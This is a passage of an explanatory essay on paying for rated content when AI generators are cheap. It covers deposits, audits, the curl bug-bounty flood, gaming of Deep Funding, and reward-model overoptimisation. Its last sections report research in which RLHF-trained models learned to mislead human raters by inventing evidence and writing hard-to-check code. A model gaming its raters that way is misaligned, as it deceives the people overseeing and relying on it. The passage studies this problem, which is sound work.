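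Their leading example is paying teachers according to students' test scores, which critics said would make teachers neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The lentil soup raises the same problem because its raters never cook it. Suppose an hour of testing is worth $30 to readers but doesn't raise the score, while an hour of polishing is worth $5 and does. A producer on a fixed fee who splits ten hours evenly between testing and polishing creates $175 of value, while one who is paid by score and spends all ten hours polishing creates $50.

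A fixed fee works only if the producer will do a reasonable job without a bonus. If the payer offers the fee to anyone for any item, it becomes payment by volume, which is an especially bad rule when a generator can produce 100,000 items. The payer would therefore have to choose its producers and agree in advance on how much they will deliver. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar difference in journalism, where a publication may pay a freelancer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage.

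They also recommend giving easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. The recipe site could pay producers based on ratings of how clear and appealing their recipes are, and pay a cook a salary to test them. That would stop the reward for good writing from drawing effort away from testing.

Another option is to ask raters for a broad judgement instead of using a narrow measure. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives Teacher Productivity* (2022) found that subjective and objective performance contracts for teachers both raised students' test scores by 0.09 standard deviations, so subjective judgement can motivate people as well as a formal measure does. But school managers spend about a third of their time on tasks such as observing teachers and giving feedback, so they know far more about the work than a rater who reads a recipe for two minutes.

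### Why cheap generation calls for a deposit

A payer can make bad submissions costly by asking for a deposit and returning it only if the item passes. Suppose an item costs c to make, passes with probability p and earns w if it does. The producer forfeits a deposit of L if it fails. The expected profit is:

profit per item = pw − (1 − p)L − c

Junk loses money only if this is negative, which means that:

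L > (pw − c) / (1 − p)

Suppose the recipe site pays $20 for each recipe that passes, and a generator makes junk recipes for 2 cents each. Raters catch 97% of them, so p is 3%. Without a deposit, each junk recipe earns 60 cents on average, for a profit of 58 cents, and a producer who submits 100,000 of them makes $58,000. A deposit of about 60 cents per recipe removes the profit.

Before AI generators, the effort of writing deterred junk as a deposit would. At $12 an hour, three minutes of writing costs 60 cents, so junk that took longer than that to write lost money. Generating a recipe costs only 2 cents, so raters would have to pass fewer than one junk recipe in 1,000 for junk to lose money. Paying less would not solve the problem, because the reward would have to fall below 67 cents to make junk unprofitable, and an honest producer who spends $9 on each recipe and passes 70% of the time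 needs at least $12.86 to break even.

The required deposit rises quickly as the generator gets better at getting past raters. If junk passes 40% of the time, the deposit must exceed $13.30. The table shows the expected profit per recipe for both kinds of junk and for the honest producer.

| Deposit | Junk that passes 3% of the time | Junk that passes 40% of the time | Honest producer who passes 70% of the time |
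|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.58 | $7.98 | $5.00 |
| $0.60 | about $0 | $7.62 | $4.82 |
| $13.30 | −$12.32 | about $0 | $1.01 |

The small deposit costs the honest producer 18 cents a recipe, but the large one, $13.30, costs $3.99, or about four-fifths of the profit. The large deposit also raises the producer's chance of losing money on a batch of ten recipes from about 5% with no deposit to about 35%. The producer must also put up $133 for the batch before the site has rated anything, which a large firm can do more easily than a home cook.

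Deposits stop working when junk passes too often. The honest producer breaks even with a deposit of $16.67 and loses money with a larger one. If junk passes about 46% of the time, any deposit large enough to stop it will also drive out the honest producer, whose higher costs offset a much higher pass rate. A payer can therefore use deposits to make up for occasional mistakes by raters, but not for raters who are fooled nearly half the time.

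### Who should keep the money

A site that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to reject good work. With a deposit of $13.30, failing a recipe saves the site $20 and earns it another $13.30. Giving the forfeited deposits to producers whose recipes pass would remove the $13.30 gain.

*Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2012) models a contest in which contributors decide whether to enter and how good to make their work. In this model, charging every entrant a small fee and adding the money to the winner's prize can also improve the best entry, compared with charging nothing. Paying people to take part does not improve the best entry, although it may improve the average one. Zhu and colleagues also propose adding entry fees to the reward pool, and they describe one way of dividing the money that maximises average quality and another that maximises the expected quality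 of the best item.

Ghosh and McAfee assume that contributors have equal costs and that the site ranks their work perfectly, so their result leaves out the generator's cost advantage and the mistakes that let junk pass. When raters do make mistakes, a deposit costs honest producers much less than a nonrefundable fee. Stopping the junk that passes 40% of the time would take a fee of $7.98 on every recipe. That would drive out the honest producer, who makes only $5, while the deposit leaves a profit of $1.01.

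### Earning permission to submit more

The payer can also make producers risk future submissions instead of money. Suppose a new account may submit ten recipes, and each recipe that passes adds two more submissions. An honest producer who passes 70% of the time gains 1.4 new submissions for each one used, so the allowance tends to grow. A producer submitting junk that passes 3% of the time gains only 0.06, so they run out after about 10.6 recipes on average and make about $6 per account. Submitting 100,000 junk recipes would take roughly 9,400 accounts.

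Under this rule, honest newcomers have to be patient, but they don't need savings. It also encourages producers to be careful with every item, because they risk losing their whole allowance. Community Notes uses a quota of this kind for AI writers. But the rule protects the payer only if a new account costs more than it can earn from junk. If junk passes 40% of the time, an account lasts for about 50 recipes and makes about $399, which would justify considerable effort to fake an identity. Producers can also build an honest record and then use the allowance for junk, or sell the account to someone who will.

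The payer can also check some contributors more closely than others. Chen, Xu and Whinston (2011), in *Moderated Online Communities and Quality of User-Generated Content*, added moderation to a model of reputation systems and considered contributors with different chances of being checked. They found that moderation generally improves the quality of information because it changes what strategic contributors gain from being useful.

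### Capped credit for checkable claims

Some recent proposals reward a narrower quality that is easier to verify. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, study AI search engines that summarise web pages and cite them. Website owners rewrite their pages to attract citations, and the rewrites tend to accumulate unsupported claims. Under the proposed rule, the search engine gives each rewritten page a credit:

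credit = λ × min(cap, credit per claim × number of supported claims)

The number λ sets the strength of the reward. A claim counts only if the original page supports it and the rewrite makes it more prominent. On a page about earbuds, for example, battery life, sweat resistance and weight earn credit, but "industry-leading" does not. The cap limits how much an owner can gain by piling up facts. The engine subtracts the credit from a suspicion score, which is high when a rewrite follows known manipulative patterns. It then moves less suspicious pages up, so owners earn visibility instead of money.

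Xu and colleagues simulated five rounds in which owners and the engine adapted to each other. AI judges rated the resulting pages 0.760 for quality on average, compared with 0.724 when the engine only warned about manipulation and 0.741 when it removed suspicious pages. The engine's answers improved less, scoring 0.520 compared with 0.506 and 0.515. The headline result looks stronger, averaging 12.1 percentage points above the best alternative, but it is a poor guide to quality. It adds the share of a rewritten page's visibility that the defence removes to the page's gain or loss relative to its original visibility. It is a poor guide because this sum can be positive only if rewriting would have raised the page's visibility with no defence in place.

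The tests of each component are more useful to a payer. Owners farmed the credit when there was no suspicion penalty, and the defence achieved almost nothing without the credit. Xu and colleagues also let owners create outside "support pages" to back up invented claims, and an engine that relied on those pages missed a substantial share of them. When owners knew the rule and optimised against it, the rule's advantage over simple warnings shrank but did not disappear.

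The rule works only for revisions, because a new page has no earlier version to support its claims and so earns no credit. It would also reward a revision for keeping a false claim from the original. A payer commissioning new items would need its own trusted evidence, such as the manufacturers' specifications for the dishwasher guides.

### Rewarding human work without detecting AI

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) proposes that a platform keep people making things by hand by paying a fixed bonus for every item whose revenue reaches a threshold. In the model, creators who work by hand bear a production cost and make something that suits their own taste, while those who use a generator bear no cost and get a random item from its usual output. The generator makes too much of some kinds of item and too little of others, so items in neglected niches have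 less competition and earn more. The revenue threshold therefore directs the bonus to those niches without the platform having to know who used AI.

Suppose audiences divide evenly between two styles of picture, but the generator makes one of them 90% of the time. Making a picture by hand costs $9, which is also what a picture earns its creator when supply matches demand. In the version of the model that Chaimanowong uses for examples, if everyone used the generator, a picture would earn about $6.70 in the common style and $20.10 in the neglected one, or about $8.05 on average. Someone who made the neglected style by hand would keep about $11.10 after the $9 cost, so some creators would switch to working by hand even without a bonus.

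A bonus persuades more of them to switch, which brings supply closer to demand and increases the platform's revenue, but not always its profit. With the numbers above, the model's formulas imply that a bonus increases profit only if the platform keeps more than about 64% of revenue. Chaimanowong puts the usual commission on major platforms at 30% to 45%.

The model also predicts that some creators will use the generator regardless of the bonus. If the bonus is too large, there may be no stable outcome. Creators crowd into a niche to collect it, their revenue falls below the threshold, the bonus disappears and they leave.

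These results hold only if creators cannot easily steer the generator towards neglected niches. The model also assumes that generated and handmade items differ in quality only in how well they match people's tastes. A payer could not simply replace revenue with a quality score, because revenue rises when a niche has too few items and a quality score does not.

### Experiments on paying for rated quality

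*Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) tested payment by rating with 1,491 volunteers who wrote fundraising messages for a food bank. Some volunteers received no performance pay. Others earned one cent for each point their message scored out of 100, plus $10 if it was among the 20 best. The researchers also varied whether people or an AI would decide the rating. To compare quality across the groups, they had a separate panel of people rate the messages.

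When volunteers expected human judges, payment increased their writing time by 42 seconds, or 14%. Their average quality rating rose only from 56.7 to 57.4, which could easily be due to chance. Extra time had little connection with better writing, since an additional 162 seconds went with an improvement of just 0.08 standard deviations. The incentive was also small, at ten cents for ten more points. Stronger incentives might have had more effect, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that paying according to ratings will improve quality much.

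The paper emphasises effort more than quality, although its *Pre-analysis Plan* listed rated quality as a primary outcome and writing time as an exploratory one. Among volunteers who received performance pay, those with an AI judge wrote for 23 seconds less than those with human judges, but the evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The reduction was concentrated among people who cared less about food shortages. Volunteers also thought AI was worse at recognising effective messages, and telling them that it used human-like criteria did not change their minds.

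A larger reward did not prevent a similar problem in Almog, Lippman and Martin's *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026). They asked 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures and paid $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. Half expected a graduate student to judge their captions, and half expected ChatGPT. Those expecting ChatGPT wrote longer captions in less time, averaging 251 characters in 85 seconds, compared with 229 characters in 94 seconds for the other group. Their captions were worse than others of the same length, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. They also appeared about twice as likely to use outside tools, based mainly on how often they pasted in text. Tool use does not explain the lower quality, because captions written with outside help tended to be better.

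Everyone in that experiment could earn the bonus, so it shows how people respond to different judges, not whether the bonus improved their work. In *Social vs. Monetary Incentives in UGC Production*, an experiment on online reviews, paying people increased the number of reviews, and telling them what other people do improved the quality. Combining the two worked best for volume and quality. None of these experiments tested the junk recipe problem, in which one producer can submit as many items as it likes.

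Judging the captions cost more than the rewards, as with the lentil soup. Almog and colleagues paid three graduate students $6,480 to grade about 4,160 captions, or $1.56 per caption, while the average bonus was 30 cents. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day of programming.

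## Rationing human ratings when content is plentiful

At the recipe site, generating a recipe costs 2 cents, and having five hired raters judge it costs $2.86. A producer who spends $100 can therefore submit 5,000 recipes, which would take about 830 hours of raters' time to judge and cost the site $14,300. A scheme can fail even if raters rarely make mistakes, because they never reach most of the items.

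Suppose the site can afford to rate 500 recipes a day, picks them at random from all submissions and pays $20 for each one that passes. Raters still catch 97% of junk. Adding junk is profitable until the chance of being rated falls to one in 30, when a junk recipe earns an average of 2 cents (1/30 × 3% × $20), the same as it costs to make. By then the site is receiving 15,000 recipes a day. An honest producer who spends $9 on a recipe with a 70% chance of passing if rated is now paid an average of 47 cents for it, and so stops submitting.

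### Two organisations that ran out of reviewers

Stack Overflow relied on volunteers to vote on answers to programming questions and remove bad ones. On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT was released, the site's moderators temporarily banned answers written with it. They explained that these answers were often wrong but looked plausible, and that people who could not check them were posting thousands of them. Someone with expertise often had to read an answer closely to find its errors, and the volunteers could not keep up.

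The ban spared volunteers from judging whether each answer was correct, but someone still had to judge whether a machine had written it. In 2023 the company told moderators to stop suspending people on suspicion of posting machine-written answers, because it believed many were innocent, and a large group of moderators went on strike that summer. The ban remained after the dispute and came to cover other generative AI. Programmers have since begun asking chatbots many of their questions instead, and the number of new questions on the site has fallen steeply.

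Curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. In April 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws in it. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the seven experienced maintainers who judged these reports were receiving three or four a week. Each report took from hours to several days to assess, and most did not describe a real security problem.

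At the end of January 2026 Stenberg announced that the rewards would stop. LWN's news item *Stenberg* quotes his complaint that the endless AI slop took a serious mental toll and was sometimes slow to debunk. The number of reports then fell substantially. Stenberg (2026) acknowledged in *curl security moves again* that ending the rewards may not have been the only reason, because the project had also changed the website where it received reports. The project went back to the old website on 1 March, still without rewards.

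The reports returned anyway, and this time most were accurate. On 14 May the project received 18 within 24 hours, as many as it would have received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026. In *The pressure* (2026), he put the average at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and said he spent nearly all his working time on them. By October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026), invented reports had been practically gone since the spring. All of the hundreds of reports the project had received in the previous few months involved AI.

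Better reports worsened the shortage of reviewers. In slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg noted that a report takes hours to days to process and that the good ones take longer. At four hours each, the 18 reports from that day in May would take one person 72 hours.

The maintainers have therefore rationed their attention. They accepted no security reports in July, and Stenberg found almost no drawbacks when he reviewed the month in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). In October, when about ten reports arrived on some days, they began handling minor flaws in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg acknowledged in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this would spread the work on each report among more people without reducing it. The project also limited each contributor to two proposed code changes at a time (Stenberg,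 weekly email, 24 October 2026).

The curl project now requests some of the many flaw reports it receives. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that on 5 November a single automated email brought 45 suspected flaws that Anthropic's scanning service had found at the project's request. Another 25 arrived a month later, and Stenberg's email of 5 December 2026 says the team postponed them all until after its next release.

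Curl has benefited from these reports, because each real flaw leads to a fix. Some of the work is repairing and documenting flaws, which a payer judging recipes would not have to do. But the case suggests that neither removing the money nor improving the generators will necessarily end a shortage of reviewers. More promisingly, AI-written reports now often include a working demonstration of the flaw, which reporters used to find laborious to prepare. A payer can demand such evidence wherever checking it takes less work than checking the item.

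### Random audits and the fines they require

A payer who cannot rate everything can rate a random share of items, pay for the rest as if they had passed, and fine producers whose audited items fail. Let q be the share rated and F the fine. As with deposits, w is the payment, p the chance that junk passes and c the cost of making it. The expected profit is:

profit per junk item = (1 − q)w + qpw − q(1 − p)F − c

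The first term is the income from escaping the audit, and the second is the income from passing it by luck. Junk loses money only if:

F > [(1 − q)w + qpw − c] / [q(1 − p)]

Suppose the recipe site rates only 5% of recipes, which cuts the cost of handling 100,000 of them from $286,000 to $14,300. A junk recipe makes an average profit of $19.01 before any fine. Raters have a 4.85% chance of rating and rejecting it, so the fine must exceed about $392 to make junk unprofitable. When the site rated every recipe, a 60-cent deposit was enough.

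With a fine just high enough to deter junk, honest producers make an average of $4.82 a recipe after the switch, the same as with full rating and the 60-cent deposit, because the fine increases only in proportion to its rarity. But their earnings depend much more on luck. In a batch of ten recipes, an honest producer has a 14% chance of at least one fine, and a single fine turns a profit of $110 into a loss of about $300.

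An anonymous producer will simply not pay $392. If L is the most that the payer can collect, usually because the producer has deposited it in advance, the share of items to rate must satisfy:

q > (w − c) / [(1 − p)(w + L)]

| Most the site can collect per failure | Share of recipes it must rate | Rating cost per recipe submitted |
|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | about 100% | $2.86 |
| $20 | 51% | $1.47 |
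| $100 | 17% | $0.49 |
| $392 | 5% | $0.14 |
| $1,000 | 2% | $0.06 |

Random audits save the most money when producers have a lot to lose. A site open to anyone with an email address has to rate nearly everything or find some other penalty, because its producers have little to lose.

One alternative is to withhold pay, which doesn't require the site to identify producers or collect fines. Suppose the site takes recipes in batches of 100, rates five at random and pays $2,000 for the whole batch if at least three pass. A batch of junk costs $2 to make and qualifies for payment about once in 4,000 attempts, so it earns 52 cents on average. An honest batch qualifies 84% of the time and makes an average profit of $774. Replacing half of it with junk cuts that profit to $67.

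However, honest producers have a 16% chance of earning nothing for $900 of work, and a home cook may need years to write 100 recipes. Like deposits, withholding pay fails when raters are easy to fool. If junk passes 40% of the time, a $2 batch of junk earns $635 on average.

A producer's reputation can also replace a fine. Suppose the site closes any account that fails an audit. With 5% of recipes rated, an account that submits only junk lasts for about 21 recipes and makes about $392. This matches the required fine because both figures are the profit per recipe divided by the chance of being caught. As with a submission quota, the threat of closure doesn't deter junk if a new account costs less than $392. The site would also close an honest account after about 67 recipes on average, so it would do better to act on a pattern of failures than on one.

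Stenberg would like rules that make accounts harder to replace, such as a minimum account age and a limit on how often someone may submit. He also expects projects will eventually need to consider how a reporter has behaved elsewhere. A shared record would make a ban a stronger penalty, but it would also put newcomers, who have no record yet, at a disadvantage.

### Predicting what a trusted person would decide

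Audits use a rating to judge one item, or at most one producer. A payer can get more out of the same rating by using it to predict how a trusted person would judge unchecked items. In *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (2016), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed doing this for website comments and called it virtual moderation.

A trusted moderator judges a small number of comments, and a machine-learning model learns to predict the moderator's decisions on the rest from readers' votes. If the moderator usually hides comments that Ann likes and keeps comments that Bob likes, a vote from Ann counts against a new comment and a vote from Bob counts in its favour.

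In the discussion of *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, the cryptographer Wei Dai described an attack on the proposed system. The attacker sets up fake accounts and finds, or writes, comments that the moderator is sure to hide. The accounts vote on these comments in a fixed pattern; for example, the first always votes up and the second always votes down. Once the model has learned to associate this pattern with hidden comments, the attacker uses it on a comment they want to suppress. The attacker can also generate so much spam that ordinary readers stop voting on it, leaving the model with only the fake accounts' votes.

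Christiano replied that, for any fixed series of comments, a suitable model will predict nearly as well as one that ignores the attackers' votes. He conceded that attackers who both write comments and vote on them can make the series harder to predict. He believed that the worst case was no worse than an ordinary flood of spam, but that virtual moderation gave people more reason to cause one. He thought the most workable defence was to admit people through existing relationships and ask outsiders to prove their identity or pay a modest fee.

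In *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, Dai (2016) suggested adding a betting market, an idea Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had proposed in 2015. The model would set the opening odds on each decision, and people who thought it was wrong could bet against it. Moderators would review the comments that caused the most disagreement. Each commenter would also have to bet that their own comment was good, which amounts to a refundable deposit.

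A commenter called Dagon objected that the market gives manipulators a new target. People could spend money to sway the automatic judgement, and anyone with influence over the moderators could profit from that influence. Christiano was optimistic about the first danger because a manipulator has to bet against everyone who disagrees, and when enough money is at stake, the profit from correcting the error can pay for a moderator's time. He admitted that the second was harder to answer.

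Another commenter, ChristianKl, pointed out that Christiano's defence assumes many people are aware of the disputed comment. That is a serious weakness when a generator can submit 100,000 items, because most will have no readers and so nobody to bet on them. A third commenter, gilch, proposed requiring people to judge two other posts before submitting one. The supply of ratings would then grow with the number of submissions, but a producer could also use a generator to do the judging.

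Predictions can also help a payer decide which items deserve several ratings. *Venire* (2024), a system for Reddit's volunteer moderators, predicts how each member of a team would respond to a case. The predictions help the team choose cases for a panel vote, since a panel vote on every case would be far too much work.

### Deep Funding and distilled human judgement

Deep Funding applies the same idea to real money, dividing funds among the open-source software projects that Ethereum depends on. Its organisers call the method distilled human judgement and explain it with the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to mark and time for only 100. She asks several AI models to mark all 1,000 without telling them which ones she has marked. She then takes the marks for the other 900 from the model whose marks were closest to hers on those 100.

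The first pilot covered about 4,300 code repositories, made up of 34 core projects and the software they rely on. Between 50 and 70 jurors compared pairs of projects, judging which mattered more to a third project and by how much. Competing models then assigned every project a share of the credit, and a combination of the most accurate models was to determine how the pilot divided more than $170,000 from Buterin.

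Model builders competed for another $30,000, divided according to each model's share of the final combination. A model that made up 30% of the combination would earn its builder $9,000. The deadline was 30 June 2025. To qualify, builders had to describe their methods publicly in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a forum thread that also offered $20,000 to people who improved the competition's design.

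The scoring formula compares a model's ratios with the jurors' ratios. Suppose a juror says that project A is four times as valuable as project B, and a model gives A 10% of the credit and B 5%. The model's ratio is 2, so its error is (ln 4 − ln 2)², or about 0.48. The model with the lowest average error on the jurors' comparisons ranks first.

A later contest, open until 6 October 2025, used 45 core projects. One entrant, duemelin, ignored all information about the projects and searched for the 45 weights that best fitted the 374 training comparisons. Ethereum's technical standards came first with 17% of the credit, followed by its most widely used software with 16% and its main programming language with 11%. These shares are plausible, but the weights fitted the comparisons poorly. The average squared error was 4.22, so the weights typically missed a juror's ratio by a factor of about eight.

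Most of this error must come from jurors contradicting themselves or one another, because Duemelin's method looks for the best possible weights and no other set could fit the same comparisons much better. There were also only about 17 comparisons per project to learn from. One prize-winning analysis found that a single juror had a disproportionate effect on the results.

With so little data, an entrant could climb the public rankings without learning anything general about what jurors value. One entrant, kwachunling, trained a neural network that treats the comparisons as links between projects. It reached the top ten of the provisional rankings but scored no points on the final hidden comparisons, and kwachunling concluded that it had overfitted. A team from Bhutan joined with five hours left and fitted a standard formula to all the published comparisons, including some previously used to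 test entries. The team was surprised to find itself soon in first place, although it knew that it had overfitted.

Other entrants tried to game the contest itself. The Bhutan team noticed that projects that won more comparisons also appeared in more of them, and tried unsuccessfully to work out the hidden results from this. A group called the Omniacs experimented with dummy accounts and admitted fitting its entry to the public rankings. Hidden comparisons are a good defence against such gaming, as long as entrants cannot repeatedly test guesses against them.

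Judges of the write-ups disagreed about whether entrants should imitate the jurors. David Gasquez, another entrant, ranked very high with a committee of language models that mimicked jurors and used no training data. Allan Niemerg gave a language model a separate persona for each juror. One judge called this "gaming the system", because the goal was to work out what projects were worth. Another judge criticised a different entrant for trying to do better than the jurors, when the point was to copy their decisions on a larger scale.

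The formula favours the second view, since it rewards only agreement with the jurors. If jurors overrate famous projects, the winning model will too, and it will apply the error to thousands of projects that no juror examined. The Bhutan team also questioned what the jurors were being asked, a problem that would remain even if a model matched them perfectly. The team argued that if the money is meant to advance Ethereum, it should go where it will do the most good in future, so an ageing project with many competitors may deserve less than its past importance suggests.

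The organisers also paid for write-ups on a small scale, based on separate human ratings. Five judges looked mainly for insight rather than a high-scoring model. They awarded $2,000 to each of the five best write-ups, including the Omniacs' account of their own gaming, and gave Niemerg a special prize of $500. They suspected that a language model had written some of the others. Duemelin's post begins with what looks like a chatbot's reply, offering a guide to running the model and preparing the write-up.

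In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe a redesign that replaces the fixed prizes with a prediction market. The prizes rewarded repeated attempts, so builders had a reason to enter several different models. In the market, traders must put money behind every prediction. They buy tokens for each project, and a token pays out according to the share of credit that jurors eventually give the project. If a token costs 10 cents and the jury awards the project 15%, the buyer makes 5 cents per token. Until the jurors decide, the market price determines the project's funding. Traders can also limit their bets to projects they know about, whereas the contest required a weight for every project.

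The pilot market covered the same 45 projects. The organisers planned to add 45 to 60 more and distribute $350,000 according to the weights, through a funding round run by the grants organisation Gitcoin. Jurors would check a project when its price was volatile or when someone paid for a check. Yeung and colleagues expect paid checks to be rare, because the threat of one should discourage manipulation. However, a manipulated price that stays steady will not trigger a check for volatility, and with little money at stake in a small project, nobody may think it worth paying for one. Random audits would at least give every project some chance of being checked.

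Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that a small jury may be noisy and biased. They suggest hiding the jurors' identities until trading ends, so that traders cannot anticipate personal biases and have to estimate a project's real value. This should help with individual biases, such as one juror's enthusiasm for a particular programming language, but it will not help with biases that most potential jurors share, such as a preference for names they recognise, because traders can predict those without knowing who is on the jury.

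## How generators trained on ratings learn to exploit them

A trader who can predict what a jury will overrate can profit from it. Training a generator on ratings can give it the same advantage without anyone predicting the jury's errors, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including recipes that raters overrated.

### Why picking the best also picks errors

Suppose a recipe's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that both vary equally across a generator's drafts, with a standard deviation of one point each. A producer who submits the highest-scoring of ten drafts can expect it to score about 2.2 points above the average draft. Only 1.1 points of that is better quality, and the rest is lucky error. When quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the real share of the gain is:

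real share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Using four times as many raters would cut the variance of independent errors to a quarter, and 80% of the gain would then be real.

If the producer chooses from 1,000 drafts instead of ten, the winner's expected score rises to 4.6 points above average and its expected quality to 2.3. The payer overestimates the recipe's quality by more, but still gets a better recipe. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that in a model like this, quality always rises with the score. Random error of this kind therefore cannot explain why generators sometimes get worse when developers optimise them too hard.

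Quality can fall when optimisation produces outputs unlike any that raters judged. For example, raters comparing recipes of 100 to 300 words might prefer the longer ones because they explain more. A reward model trained on those choices may give its highest scores to recipes of 2,000 words, which few people would want to read while cooking. Gao and colleagues saw trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

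### How far quality rises before it falls

Gao and colleagues needed far more human judgements to measure the effect than they could afford, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. The large model labelled 100,000 comparisons between a language model's answers, and the team used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked how the large one scored the results.

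They measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised generator has moved from the original. To calculate it, one divides each output's probability under the optimised generator by its probability under the original, takes the logarithm, and averages over the optimised generator's outputs. The divergence is zero if the two generators behave identically, and large if the optimised one often produces outputs that the original rarely produces. For picking the best of n outputs, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms.

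If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the results for picking the best of n fit a simple law:

true quality = d(a − bd)

Quality is measured relative to the original generator's average, which is set to zero. The value of a determines how fast quality rises at first, and b determines how strongly exploitation of the reward model lowers it. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. The table uses illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2.

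| Outputs to choose from | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

With these values, choosing from ten drafts already gives 72% of the greatest possible gain. Choosing from 60,000 gives a slightly worse result than choosing from 100, but no producer would write enough drafts for the result to fall back to the starting level.

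Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because each training step starts from the generator the last one produced. Its law has a different form, d(a − b log d). It also needs a much larger KL divergence than picking the best of n for the same improvement, so a value of d that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models performed little better than chance. A generator with five times as many parameters started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

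The experiment leaves out errors by human raters. It treated the large reward model's labels as correct by definition, so the decline came entirely from the smaller models' failure to predict them. When people supply the labels, they may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their law does not cover such errors, and they warn that it may break down for generators that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

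Some developers skip the reward model and train a generator directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, rises and then falls under this kind of training too. The reinforcement learning formula and a quadratic curve in d, like the best-of-n law, both fitted the results well, and about equally so. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline.

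A more important revision concerns the amount of data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a ceiling on the gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the term containing M, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling. For best-of-n sampling, this means the number of drafts worth choosing from grows at most roughly in proportion to M. Ignoring p, increasing M from 1,000 to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

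Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model as the source of truth. For their smallest trained reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best quality achieved, compared with 99.0% for a curve proportional to log M and 80.3% for one proportional to the square root of M. The results are strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The researchers left tests with human preferences for future work.

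### Real raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to show clearly that ordinary RLHF can produce a generator that misleads real people, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks for which they already knew the correct answers. In one, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

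The researchers hired 35 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork to judge the answers and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They did not know whether the model had produced the work before or after training.

The team trained the question-answering model with one of two reward models, based either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule because raters in a trial had usually written two or three simple tests.

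| Task and training signal | Rise in raters' approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that raters approved) rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only from problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in problem difficulty cannot explain the rise.

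Carelessness does not explain the higher error rates either. Raters earned $3 for a correct judgement of an answer and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and those judging programs could earn up to $9. The program raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, and wrote slightly more tests. In every case, error rates rose for at least 71% of raters, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

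The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments were also more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed easily. The trained programming model wrote programs that were hard to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

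Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgement. Those models gave more correct answers, and their errors misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small by current standards, at about seven billion parameters each, and better raters with more time might have made fewer mistakes. But the raters' three minutes was already more than the two minutes the recipe site allows for each recipe. Under that site's costs, deposits stopped working once about 46% of junk passed. In this experiment, all three approval rates for wrong outputs were above that level after training. A payer who sets a deposit based on untrained generators could find that it no longer deters anyone once producers have trained theirs.

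### Simulated shoppers, voters and readers

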